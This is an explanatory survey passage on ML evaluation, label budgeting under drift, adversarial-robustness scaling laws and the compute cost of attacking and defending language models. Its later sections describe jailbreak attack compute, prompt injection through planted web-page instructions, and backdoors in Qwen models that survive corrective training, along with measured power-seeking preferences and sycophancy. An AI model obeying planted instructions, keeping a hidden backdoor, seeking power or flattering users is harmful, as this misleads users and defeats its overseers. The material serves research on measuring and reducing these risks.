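The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front gives a tenfold error about the same penalty whether the true rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. With α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low have about the same penalty, while with α = 2 the low estimate's penalty is nearly five times the high estimate's. For any single event, the penalty is smallest when the estimate equals the true probability, so penalizing low estimates more heavily does not reward overestimating on purpose.

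They applied the score to a related problem, estimating how likely a small model is to rank a particular next token first when the input is random. One method searches the model's internal activations through a series of increasingly rare levels. Another recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent, and tends to overestimate the probability. At α = 1.5, the first method was better on two of three models and about equal on the third. At α = 2, the second method was better because its overestimates avoided more of the heavier penalty.

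The reference values have errors too. Parulekar and Liu used probabilities from 4.3 billion random samples, in which an event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times on average. The reference value for such an event therefore has a relative standard error of about 48%.

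## Replayed data streams: when to buy labels as conditions change

When conditions change, a developer has to buy new labels to check whether earlier measurements of the model still hold and to retrain it. The inputs arrive in order, the developer doesn't know what will come next, and each label used now leaves one fewer for later.

Suppose a developer can buy 100 labels over 100 weeks. Buying early has an advantage because a label bought in week 1 can improve the answers in every later week, while one bought in week 90 can improve only the last ten. But if a software update in week 60 makes the old labels useless, a developer who has already bought all 100 cannot buy new ones for the remaining 40 weeks.

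The developer has to decide when to buy labels, how many to buy at a time, and which items to label. To compare rules for these decisions, researchers replay a recorded stream with known labels and reveal a label only when the rule being tested calls for buying it.

### Pacing a label budget

Test-time adaptation normally uses no labels. The model adjusts itself to become more confident on incoming inputs, which can reinforce its mistakes over a long stream. In *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, Gui, Li and Ji (2024) added a small number of labels, capped over the whole stream. Their method groups uncertain inputs by similarity and requests labels when new groups appear. It also keeps training on inputs that the original model answered confidently, so that the model does not forget its original task.

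In one test, a model trained on photographs classified paintings, cartoons and sketches in turn. With fewer than 300 labels, it got 75.4% of the sketches right as they arrived, compared with 54.6% for the best method without labels. Its accuracy on photographs was still 98.8% at the end.

Later methods labelled a fixed number of items in every batch, at first three and then one. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, instead let the developer label only some of the batches. Their method handles each batch of 64 images as follows:

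1. Score the batch by counting the images on which the model is fairly confident. The measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is low when the model puts most of its probability p on a few classes. An image counts if its entropy is below 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, this limit equals the uncertainty of an even choice among 16.
2. Calculate the "budget debt", which is the number of labels that the target rate would have bought by now minus the number actually bought.
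3. Set the threshold so that a share r + debt/50 of the last 250 batch scores would have passed it, where r is the target rate.
4. If the batch passes, label one image. Choose the image on which the model's probabilities differ most from those of a smoothed average of its recent versions.
5. Update the model to be more confident on the batch in general and to give the right answer on the labelled image. The second goal has nine times the weight of the first.

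With a target of one label for every two batches, the method should have bought 100 labels after 200 batches. If it has bought 110, the debt is −10, and the share of batches that qualify falls from 50% to 30%. If it is 25 labels ahead, a batch qualifies only if its score matches or beats the best recent score. A separate rule forces a purchase whenever the method is more than one label behind its target. The method can therefore buy labels ahead of schedule but can save almost none for later.

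Huzaifa and colleagues buy labels when the model is confident. They argue that a single correction works best when the model already handles most of the batch well, because the update is then less noisy. Scoring batches by their average entropy instead gave an error 0.8 percentage points higher, on average. Within a batch, the method looks for an image on which the model is still changing its answer. The most uncertain images were often too ambiguous for one label to help.

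On ImageNet-K, a set of 50,000 sketches in 1,000 classes, the paper reports a headline error of 57.2% with at most 0.5 labels per batch, compared with 58.0% for EATTA, an earlier method that uses one label per batch. The advantage is smaller in the detailed results, where 57.2% is the new method's error with one label per batch and 58.0% is EATTA's average over three datasets. All figures in the table are for the same vision transformer, a common type of image network.

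| Choice of image | Choice of batches | Labels per batch | Error on ImageNet-K | Average error on three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATTA | All | 1 | 58.2% | 58.0% |
| WISE-ATTA | All | 1 | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| EATTA | Evenly spaced | 0.5 | 59.0% | 58.7% |
| WISE-ATTA | Evenly spaced | 0.5 | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| WISE-ATTA | Paced by score | 0.5 | 58.0% | 57.6% |

With half as many labels, the new method still did slightly better than EATTA, by 0.2 points on ImageNet-K and 0.4 on average. The last two rows show the gain from good timing alone, which was 0.6 points on ImageNet-K and 0.9 on average. On an older type of network, the average gain was only 0.3 points.

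The number of labels mattered more than their timing, at least at first. ImageNet-K is split into about 780 batches. The first 156 labels, or one for every five batches, lowered the vision transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%. Increasing this to one label per batch took more than 600 additional labels and lowered the error by only about two more points.

On ImageNet-K, the method bought the most labels at the start of the stream and steadily fewer after that. Huzaifa and colleagues explain that labels help most when conditions are new to the model. But every image in ImageNet-K is a sketch, so conditions change only once, at the start, and there is little reason to save labels for later. Another of their tests, which is closer to the problem of an unknown future, runs through 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, without resetting the model between them. There, good timing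 lowered the older network's error from 54.9% to 54.2%.

The method can also save computation. With one label for every five batches, updating the model only on the labelled batches raised the average error of the two networks from 55.7% to 55.8%. The developer can therefore skip four updates in five, although the model still has to process every batch to score it.

### Two years of network traffic

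Image streams like these are assembled from existing datasets, whereas *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) uses a real sequence of events. The data are 3.8 million records of network connections made in a laboratory by 21 types of household device, such as smart speakers, cameras and plugs. A classifier had to identify the device from 22 statistics about each connection, such as the number of packets and the time between them. An internet provider could use such a classifier to warn customers about devices with known security flaws.

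They measured performance by macro F1. For each device, precision is the share of connections the classifier attributed to it that came from it, and recall is the share of its connections that the classifier attributed to it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these F1 scores over all devices, so a device with little traffic counts as much as a busy one.

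The classifier was trained on traffic from the last three months of 2021 and had a macro F1 of 0.974 on other connections from the same months. Without retraining, its performance began to decline around the middle of 2022, then partly recovered in late 2023. Recall stayed steady for six devices, declined for 11, and fell and then recovered for four. A drop in performance may therefore be temporary, and labels bought to correct it may soon stop being useful.

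Labelling every connection and retraining each week removed almost all of the decline, but took about 33,000 labels a week. Azizi and colleagues built a drift detector to reduce this number. It learns which values of each statistic are common for each device, then flags a connection if any of its values would be rare for the device the classifier predicts. When the classifier and detector were left unchanged for two years, the detector flagged 77% of the misidentified connections but also about half of the correctly identified ones.

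Labelling only the connections that the detector flagged required labels for 2.66% of the traffic and gave an average macro F1 of 0.917. When the researchers instead labelled connections chosen uniformly at random, at the rate the detector flagged them, macro F1 rose to 0.965. The two rules did not use equal numbers of labels, because the second labelled 10.15% of the traffic. The detector learned from the new labels in both cases. When the new labels covered only connections it had flagged, it flagged fewer each week and fell behind the changes in the traffic.

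In the week from 30 July 2022, F1 for the Google Nest Mini fell from 0.94 to 0.45. The flagged connections covered only part of the device's new behaviour, and after retraining on them, F1 was 0.39 the following week.

A fairer test limited every rule to roughly 0.1% of traffic, or about 33 labels a week.

| Which connections | How many | Traffic labelled | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | Full 0.1% every week | 0.100% | 0.897 |
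| Uniformly random | Random rate up to 0.1% | 0.050% | 0.880 |
| Uniformly random | Rate set by the drift detector | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| Uniformly random | Rate set by classifier confidence | 0.087% | 0.894 |
| Least confident | Full 0.1% every week | 0.100% | 0.885 |
| Least confident for each predicted device | About 0.1%, at least one per device | 0.123% | 0.891 |

At the same cost, retraining on randomly chosen connections worked better than retraining on those the classifier was least confident about. The test did not include connections picked by the detector, so the evidence against using those is less direct.

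The rule in the third row sets each week's labelling rate to

0.1% × (connections flagged this week / most flagged in any week so far).

If the detector flags 3,000 connections and the record is 6,000, the rate is 0.05%. Over two years, this rule used about 600 fewer labels than the roughly 3,400 used at the full rate, and its macro F1 was 0.004 lower. Azizi and colleagues conclude that a drift detector is better for deciding how many connections to label than for deciding which ones.

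The first half of that conclusion rests on a small difference. The experiments did not include a constant rate of 0.083%. Linear interpolation between the first two rows gives a macro F1 of 0.891 at that rate, only 0.002 below the detector's result, and repeated runs of the detector's rule varied by about 0.005. Much of the benefit may therefore come from buying more labels than the random-rate rule did. The detector's rule also gives up the labels it does not use in a quiet week, instead of saving them for a week with more changes.

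Random choice worked best here, while Huzaifa and colleagues gained from choosing the image carefully. The results probably differ because of how the two systems learn. WISE-ATTA makes one small correction to an existing model from each label, so it needs an item that moves the model in a useful direction. The traffic classifier is retrained on all its labels, so together they have to represent the traffic. A weakness of random choice at this budget is that a device that produces 1% of the connections gets a label only about once every three weeks.

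### Choosing between audits, adaptation and a fallback

Buying labels is only one possible response to a change. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, designed a controller that chooses among seven actions, each with a price in arbitrary units:

| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Correct the model's stated confidence | 0.2 |
| Hand uncertain cases to a person | 0.3 |
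| Adapt the model without labels | 1.0 |
| Return to an earlier version | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12.0 |
| Buy labels | 0.05 each |

The controller first estimates what kind of change has occurred by comparing recent inputs, and the model's confidence on them, with those from a normal period. The inputs may look different, the correct answers for the same inputs may have changed, or the change may affect only one group.

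It then audits the model by labelling a random sample of the latest 1,024 inputs whose labels could have arrived by now. The measured error plus a safety margin gives a "risk certificate", an upper bound on the model's error over those inputs. Unlike a certificate from a fixed label set, it has to remain valid through repeated checks. An audit takes 8 labels in quiet periods, 32 when there are signs of change or the bound is near its limit, and 64 when the bound exceeds the limit, which is an error of 20%. Above 20%, the controller hands uncertain cases to a person and schedules a return to the earlier version or a retraining. Below 20%, it picks the cheaper action with the largest value of

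expected benefit − λ × price,

where λ sets how much costs count. A benefit of 1 means that the action should lower the error by 10 percentage points within 150 steps.

Suppose the controller is sure that the correct answers have changed. From simulations, it expects a benefit of 0.75 from buying labels, 0.30 from adapting without them and 0.20 from correcting the stated confidence. If λ is 0.5 and a purchase consists of 32 labels, the net values are:

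| Price per label | Buy 32 labels | Adapt without labels | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.59 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | −0.85 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

The controller would buy labels at the lowest of the three prices and only correct the stated confidence at the other two. In this example, it stops buying labels once their price exceeds about 0.04. Its choice depends on a benefit estimated in simulation, so an error in that estimate could make it skip labels that are needed.

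Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue images from a series of hospitals. They report that as the price per label rose from 0.01 to 0.10, the controller audited less often and relied more on adaptation and on handing cases to people. Returning to an acceptable error took 70 steps instead of 58, and total cost rose by only 7%. At a price of 0.05, the controller's error never exceeded 20%, and its total cost was 24.6. Without the certificate, its error exceeded 20% in seven steps, and the total cost was 18.7. Continuous adaptation exceeded 20% error in three steps, at a total cost of 58.0.

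These results do not follow from the settings in the paper. The safety margin for an audit of n labels at step t is

√(ln(π²n²/(6δ_t)) / (2n)),

where δ_t is the part of the allowed 5% failure probability that belongs to step t. For the largest audit, 64 labels, the margin is about 31 percentage points at the first step and 45 at step 1,000. The bound would exceed 20% even if the audit found no errors, so the controller would stay in its fallback mode permanently. The reported figures are therefore weak evidence that such a controller works.

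The formula itself gives a valid but very cautious bound. At step 1,000, it takes about 370 labels with no errors to certify a 20% limit, compared with 14 for a single check at 95% confidence. The difference arises partly because the bound covers every step and lets the controller decide during an audit when to stop, and partly because it relies on a loose inequality. The paper's total budget of 3,000 labels covers only eight audits of that size.

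A certificate for recent inputs can also lag behind a sudden change. If the error jumps from 5% to 50%, the average over a window of 1,024 inputs passes 20% only after 342 new inputs have entered. A shorter window would react faster but contain fewer cases to sample.

### Labels that arrive late

In the experiments described so far, WISE-ATTA received each label without delay. When Huzaifa and colleagues delayed the labels, the vision transformer's error on ImageNet-K rose sharply.

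| Delay | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| 50 batches | 67.9% |
| 100 batches | 71.9% |
| 150 batches | 92.2% |
| 200 batches | 93.0% |

With no labels, the error was 66.8%, so labels that arrived 50 batches late were already worse than none. Evenly spaced labels still led to an error of 89.9% at the longest delay, so using labels early was not the cause. By the time a label arrives, the model has changed, and a correction chosen for its earlier state can push it in the wrong direction. The older type of network was much less sensitive to delay, and its error rose only from 64.6% to 66.2%.

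The traffic classifier uses one week's labels to prepare for the next, so it has a built-in delay. Late labels are less dangerous there because each retraining starts from the whole collection, in which an old label is still a correct example of old traffic. Retraining this way is more stable than making a small update, but it takes more computation and storage. Developers who expect labels to arrive late could also use them mainly for measurement. A late audit still correctly describes past inputs, though it may no longer describe current ones.

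### What a replay leaves out

A replay tests every rule on the same history, which makes comparisons fair, but it is only one history. Azizi and colleagues repeated their random choices ten times, and macro F1 at the full 0.1% rate varied by about 0.004. That variation reflects which connections happened to receive labels, not how results might differ over another two years with different software updates at different times. Their data also come from one laboratory, a fixed set of 21 devices and one kind of encrypted traffic, while customers keep buying new devices.

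The recorded stream also stays the same whatever the model does. In deployment, spammers who notice that a filter has improved will change tactics, and users may stop submitting the cases that a model keeps getting wrong.

Researchers can also replay a stream many times with different settings, but a developer sees each stream only once. Huzaifa and colleagues varied their method's settings on three of their evaluation datasets. Average error changed by at most about 0.5 points, which suggests that the method does not need careful tuning, but the gains from timing on those datasets were only 0.3 to 0.9 points. A developer could guard against such effects by choosing the settings on the first part of a recorded stream and testing them on the rest.

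## Fitted scaling laws: what robustness costs in training compute

In the replayed streams, labels were the scarce resource. A developer who wants a model to withstand altered inputs may run out of compute first, because adversarial training uses so much of it. Researchers fit scaling laws to estimate how much compute a given level of robustness requires.

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. Researchers train many fairly small models, fit the formula to the results, and then calculate what a much larger run should achieve. Suppose a model's error is 45% after training on 1 million examples, 25% after 10 million and 15% after 100 million. These results fit the formula

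error = 5% + 40% × (millions of examples)^(−0.3).

Each tenfold increase in data halves the part of the error above a floor of 5%. A formula with no floor, in which each tenfold increase lowers the error by 42%, fits nearly as well, giving errors of 45%, 26% and 15%. But at 1 trillion examples, the formula with a floor predicts an error of 5.6%, compared with 1.7% for the one without. Formulas that fit the same experiments can therefore give very different predictions for a run thousands of times larger.

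### The cost of one training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such laws to adversarially trained image models. They first measured the compute in a single training step in units of forward passes, each of which calculates the model's answer for one input. An ordinary training step takes the compute of about three forward passes, because it consists of one forward pass and one backward pass, which works out how to change the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) and takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

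Adversarial training usually searches for a harmful alteration in ten steps, which adds up as follows:

- one forward pass for the model's answer on the unaltered image,
- 20 for the search, because each of its ten steps takes a forward pass and a cheaper backward pass that works out changes to the image only, and
- six for the final update, which uses both the unaltered and the altered image.

That makes 27 forward passes, or nine times the compute of an ordinary training step. A one-step search would reduce the total to nine passes, but Zhai and colleagues got almost no robustness with it.

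### A law for robust image models

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of one type of image network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of the CIFAR-10 classes. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, which is 0 for a perfect generator. For a model with N weights and D training images, their formula is

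loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16.

The loss combines errors on ordinary and altered images. In the fitted law, a larger model reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither reduces the floor, E, which is higher when the images are of lower quality. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

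They fitted the five main constants to 40 runs on the best images, then held those constants fixed and fitted the two exponents for image quality to runs on three other sets. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two further sets not used for fitting. They converted the loss into robust accuracy with a linear equation, robust accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss.

Training these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D operations in total. According to the formula, the best N for a given compute budget grows as the budget to the power 0.49 and the best D as the budget to the power 0.51, so ten times the compute should go into about three times as many weights and three times as many images. The table applies the formula to several budgets, with weights and images given for the best generator, which had an FID of 1.65.

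| Training operations | Weights | Images | Robust accuracy, best generator | Robust accuracy, perfect generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 65 million | 200 million | 70% | 74% |
| 10²¹ | 200 million | 640 million | 73% | 78% |
| 10²² | 620 million | 2.1 billion | 76% | 81% |
| 10²⁵ | 18 billion | 70 billion | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 5 trillion | 25 trillion | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 84% | 90% |

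At 10²¹ operations, moving to a perfect generator would add more accuracy than ten times the compute.

The split also depends on image quality. In a separate fit to the worst generator's images, the best model size grew as the compute budget to the power 0.73, and the best number of images grew as the budget to the power 0.27. Extra low-quality images add little, so more of the compute should go into the model.

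Within the range of the experiments, using the law improved real models. According to the law, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. A model with 79 million weights and the same budget reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point higher, and took less than a third of the compute to run. A developer who will run the model many times can choose an even smaller one, because a model half the ideal size reaches the same loss with only about 10% more training compute.

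Bartoldson and colleagues then trained the model with 74% robust accuracy mentioned earlier. They trained its 366 million weights on 500 million generated images, using some of them twice. The model classified 93.7% of unaltered images correctly.

### How firm the plateau is

Bartoldson and colleagues drew pessimistic conclusions from the 90% plateau. They estimated that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with perfect images. That is about 700 million times the compute used to train their best model, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

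These figures extrapolate far beyond the largest run used to fit the formula, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The plateau also depends on the choice of formula, as in the example at the start of this section. The paper fits three formulas, one of which has no floor. For one set of generated images and a budget of 10²⁵ operations, the formula without a floor gives a loss of 0.50 (88% robust accuracy by the conversion above), and the other two give 0.61 (80%) and 0.63 (79%).

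The loss of 0.50 is already below the floors of the other two formulas for the same images. If the formula without a floor were right, about 7,000 times the compute of the best model would bring robust accuracy close to 90%. The experiments stop too early to show which formula is right, so the evidence for the split between weights and images is much better than that for the limit.

### Altered images that no longer fit their labels

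Bartoldson and colleagues also examined whether the images could explain the plateau. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy, fooled their best model on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the altered versions.

They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people mistook the altered image for the same wrong class, such as when a horse now looked like another animal. In the rest, nobody could clearly see any object of the right class.

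Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on all the altered images would be 90.5%, close to the formula's plateau. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

The theorems on robust learning mostly assumed that an altered input keeps its original label, and this study shows that the assumption fails for about 7% of a standard test. A developer who uses compute to push robust accuracy towards 100% would partly be training the model to give answers that people consider wrong. The agreement between 90.5% and the plateau is weaker evidence, because the study had only three human raters, all members of the research team, and the alterations were designed to fool the network, not people.

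### The record in 2026 and its cost in accuracy

The record has risen only slightly since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the public ranking whose entries run to 2024, at 75.3% robust and 93.6% ordinary accuracy.

A different type of network, the vision transformer, came close to this in 2025, with 75.0% robust and 95.8% ordinary accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports this result and the gains from a larger model, longer training and both together. The compute column below is an estimate from their training speeds.

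| Change | Compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 71.3% |
| Larger model | about 3 times | 72.2% |
| Three times as much training | 3 times | 72.5% |
| Larger model and five times as much training | about 16 times | 75.0% |

The gain in the last row is 3.7 points. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a little over three points for a sixteenfold increase in compute from similar accuracy, so progress with compute seems to be about equally slow for both types of network.

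Robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, which Bunzel measured for 186 robust models. The 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking were, on average, 12 percentage points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary model, and 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust models trailed the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the ten most robust trailed by 21 points. None of these comparisons holds compute fixed, and about half of the design-matched comparisons use a related network because no figure exists for the exact one.

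Milder kinds of robustness improve with model size alone. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) averages the failure rates of image models over random noise, masks, blurred or damaged images, and artistic versions of objects. This average falls by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. The trend cannot continue past about 35 billion weights, where the fitted line reaches zero. It is also weak evidence about robustness to deliberate alterations.

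### Attack and defence in language models

Most of the work on language models uses them as classifiers, because that makes it clear whether an alteration has changed the answer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights on tasks such as recognising spam and judging whether a film review is positive.

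Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one of the largest. But on spam, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked at every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues altered 200 examples to fool the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Ordinary accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image models. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they needed more in total.

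Attackers can use more compute too. For each model, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, and the defender used four times as much compute, the attacker would need only twice as much. So when both sides double their compute, the attack succeeds more often.

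The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, because attacks on larger models took more compute for a given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues, but they did not observe this at any model size. The slope was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The defender's and attacker's compute are not directly comparable, because training happens once and protects every later use, while the attacker's figures cover altering a single input. A slope below 1 therefore shows that the defender's position worsens as both sides use more compute, but it does not show that attacks already take less compute in total. Howe and colleagues tested only adversarial training. A company can add other defences, such as separate filters or longer reasoning when the model answers,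 which could change the slope.

### The burden exponent

A developer planning a larger model needs to know whether safety training will take a growing share of the budget. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, published in October, proposes to answer this separately for each kind of failure. The "burden" is the effort it takes to bring a model to a fixed safety target by a given method, and the framework assumes that it grows as

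burden = a × N^α,

where N is the model's size and a is a constant. The effort can be the number of failures to correct, the data or compute needed to correct them, or the ability that the model loses in the process.

Suppose the developer's total budget is proportional to N, and safety training takes 1% of it for the smallest model. The exponent α then determines how that share changes as N grows.

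| α | Effort for a model 10 times larger | Share of budget, 10 times larger | Share of budget, 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 times | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 10 times | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2% | 32% |

When α is below 1, safety training needs more compute as size increases, but its share of the budget shrinks. When α is 1, the share stays the same. When α is above 1, the share grows until safety training needs more than the whole budget. With α at 1.5, this happens at 10,000 times the original size.

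Whether safety training takes a growing share of compute depends on α and on how the total budget grows. If developers increase data in proportion to model size, as the law for images implies they should, training compute grows roughly as N², and safety training's share grows only if α is above 2.

Canale also proves that if the burdens of several risks add up, the risk with the largest exponent eventually dominates. Suppose one risk takes 0.9% of the budget at the smallest size and has an exponent of 0.6, while another takes 0.1% and has an exponent of 1.2. At 100 times the size, their combined share has fallen to 0.39%, and a line through those two sizes gives an apparent α of 0.80. At a million times the smallest size, the share is 1.6% and rising. A fit to small models can therefore show a falling share even though the share eventually rises.

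### Measured exponents

Canale estimated α for robustness by reanalysing the junk-email results of Howe and colleagues under a preregistered plan. The data covered eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, with two runs at each size. The burden was the compute that adversarial training, including the search for alterations, needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% or less. Ordinary accuracy also had to stay within two points of its starting value.

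All 16 runs reached the target, and the estimate of α was 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute (2.6 to 6 times across the interval). The exponent for the number of training examples was −0.42, so the larger model needed about 60% fewer examples. Models of every size were pretrained on the same amount of data, so pretraining compute was proportional to N. As a share of pretraining compute, the compute needed for robustness fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

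Estimates for three other tasks ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. When the models trained against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, so the exponent depends on the training method as well as the risk.

The estimate may be too low because the training differed by size. The smallest model had up to 60 rounds, in which the attack grew stronger slowly, while the largest had five. This probably inflated the compute used for small models and made compute seem to grow more slowly with size. The four smallest sizes had the same number of rounds, but their estimate of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the main estimate is too low. All the models were also small classifiers facing one type of attack, whereas an assistant that writes free-form answers can fail in many more ways.

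Canale therefore ran a pilot on risks closer to those of assistants, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights and the same correction method at every size. The last two rows below are for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off) in models with up to 14 billion weights. The intervals are jointly valid at 95% confidence.

| Behaviour to correct | Target rate | α | Interval |
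|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10% or less | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky preferences, such as seeking power | 5% or less | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 55% or less | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Backdoor with a known trigger | 10% or less | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | 10% or less | no estimate | – |

Only the first two intervals are clearly below 1. In a repeat of these two tests on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights, the exponents were −0.53 and 0.30. For agreement with the user, the data do not show whether the share of compute would rise or fall. When the developer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor at every size. When the developer did not know the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. In that case, the developer's main problem was finding the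 failure, and the exponent does not include the effort of the search.

The favourable result for false answers is partly due to the choice of target. Before any correction, the largest model gave false answers 12% of the time, already close to the 10% target, while the smallest gave them 53% of the time. When Canale instead calculated the compute needed to halve each model's initial rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00.

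The exponents also rose with model size. Among models with at least 7 billion weights, the estimates were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky preferences, so the low exponents for the whole range come largely from the smaller models. The tests used questions with two possible answers, and a model may have learned to do well on that format without changing how it writes longer answers.

Training a model to avoid false answers also lowered its rate of risky preferences, by 16 percentage points on average, so the burdens of different risks may not simply add up as the framework assumes. The burden also excludes evaluation, which took 45% to 71% of the processor time for models with at least 3 billion weights.

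### Measuring robustness by the attacker's compute

An attack's success rate depends on how much effort the attacker makes. A test that allows ten attempts counts a model that fails on the first attempt the same as one that fails on the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) proposes measuring robustness by the number of computing operations an attack uses. Security engineers have long rated systems in a similar way, by the work needed to break them.

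Their main measure is the average compute an attack has used per harmful request by the time it has succeeded on half of the requests. This includes the operations of the model under attack, any other model that helps the attacker, and a model that judges the answers. Of three attacks on Qwen2.5 models, the table shows the ones that needed the least and the most compute, in trillions of operations.

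| Weights | Cheapest attack | Most expensive attack | Success of cheapest attack within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8 | 20 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 13 | 174 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 23 | 400 | 94% |

The largest model appears 20 times as robust as the smallest against the attack that needs the most compute, but it is less than three times as robust against the attack that needs the least. Because an attacker can choose the latter, anyone who uses this measure should report the lowest compute needed by any known attack.

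Much of the increase also comes from model size rather than resistance. Each attempt on the largest model takes about 14 times as many operations as the same attempt on the smallest. Howe and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing attack compute by the model's pretraining compute.

The measure is more informative for models of the same size. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared successive training stages of one model with 8 billion weights. After training on example answers, the attack that used the least compute needed 52 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests. This fell to 41 trillion after training on people's preferences between answers, and to 26 trillion after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The later training was meant to make the model more useful, but it also roughly halved the compute an attack needed. Over the same stages, the attack's success rate within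 ten attempts rose from 50% to 90%.

Averages can also hide weak points. In a model with dedicated safety training, the effort needed to reach 50% success varied about fivefold across categories of harmful request. This resembles the gap between average and worst-group error. Developers could use these figures to decide which categories need more safety training.

The paper's absolute compute figures need checking before anyone uses them as thresholds. By its formula and typical text lengths, judging a single answer takes at least 29 trillion operations, which is more than several of the totals it reports for a whole attack. Attackers can also save some compute by preparing an attack on a small model and reusing it on a larger one, which succeeded on 15% of requests in one test. The study covers three attacks and models with at most 8 billion weights, and none of the attacks adapted to a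 particular defence, so a determined attacker might need less compute than the study reports.

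## Experiments on answer-time compute: longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Adversarial training uses compute once, before release, while longer reasoning or repeated attempts use more compute with every answer. But the developer can reserve that answer-time compute for the answers that matter most.

### Longer reasoning against hostile inputs

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can make this reasoning longer or shorter. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied its length in o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and gave the models no information about the attacks. The tests included

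- mathematics problems, with hostile text in a passage that the models had instructions to ignore,
- factual questions to answer from a web page that contained planted instructions,
- requests to break rules that left no room for interpretation, and
- harmful requests of the kind that chatbots normally refuse.

In the mathematics problems, an attack succeeded only if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one, so there were no borderline cases to judge. On these and the other clear-cut tasks, attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. In a few cases it rose at first, probably because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

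Harmful requests were the main exception. Attackers often found a wording that did not clearly break the policy, and even people disagreed about which answers were harmful. A model can only enforce a rule if the rule is clear, the model has learned it or been given it, and the model can distinguish its instructions from the data it is reading. Zaremba and colleagues did not test whether longer reasoning helps meet these conditions. Their results show that longer reasoning helps a model that already has a clear rule apply it to an unfamiliar case.

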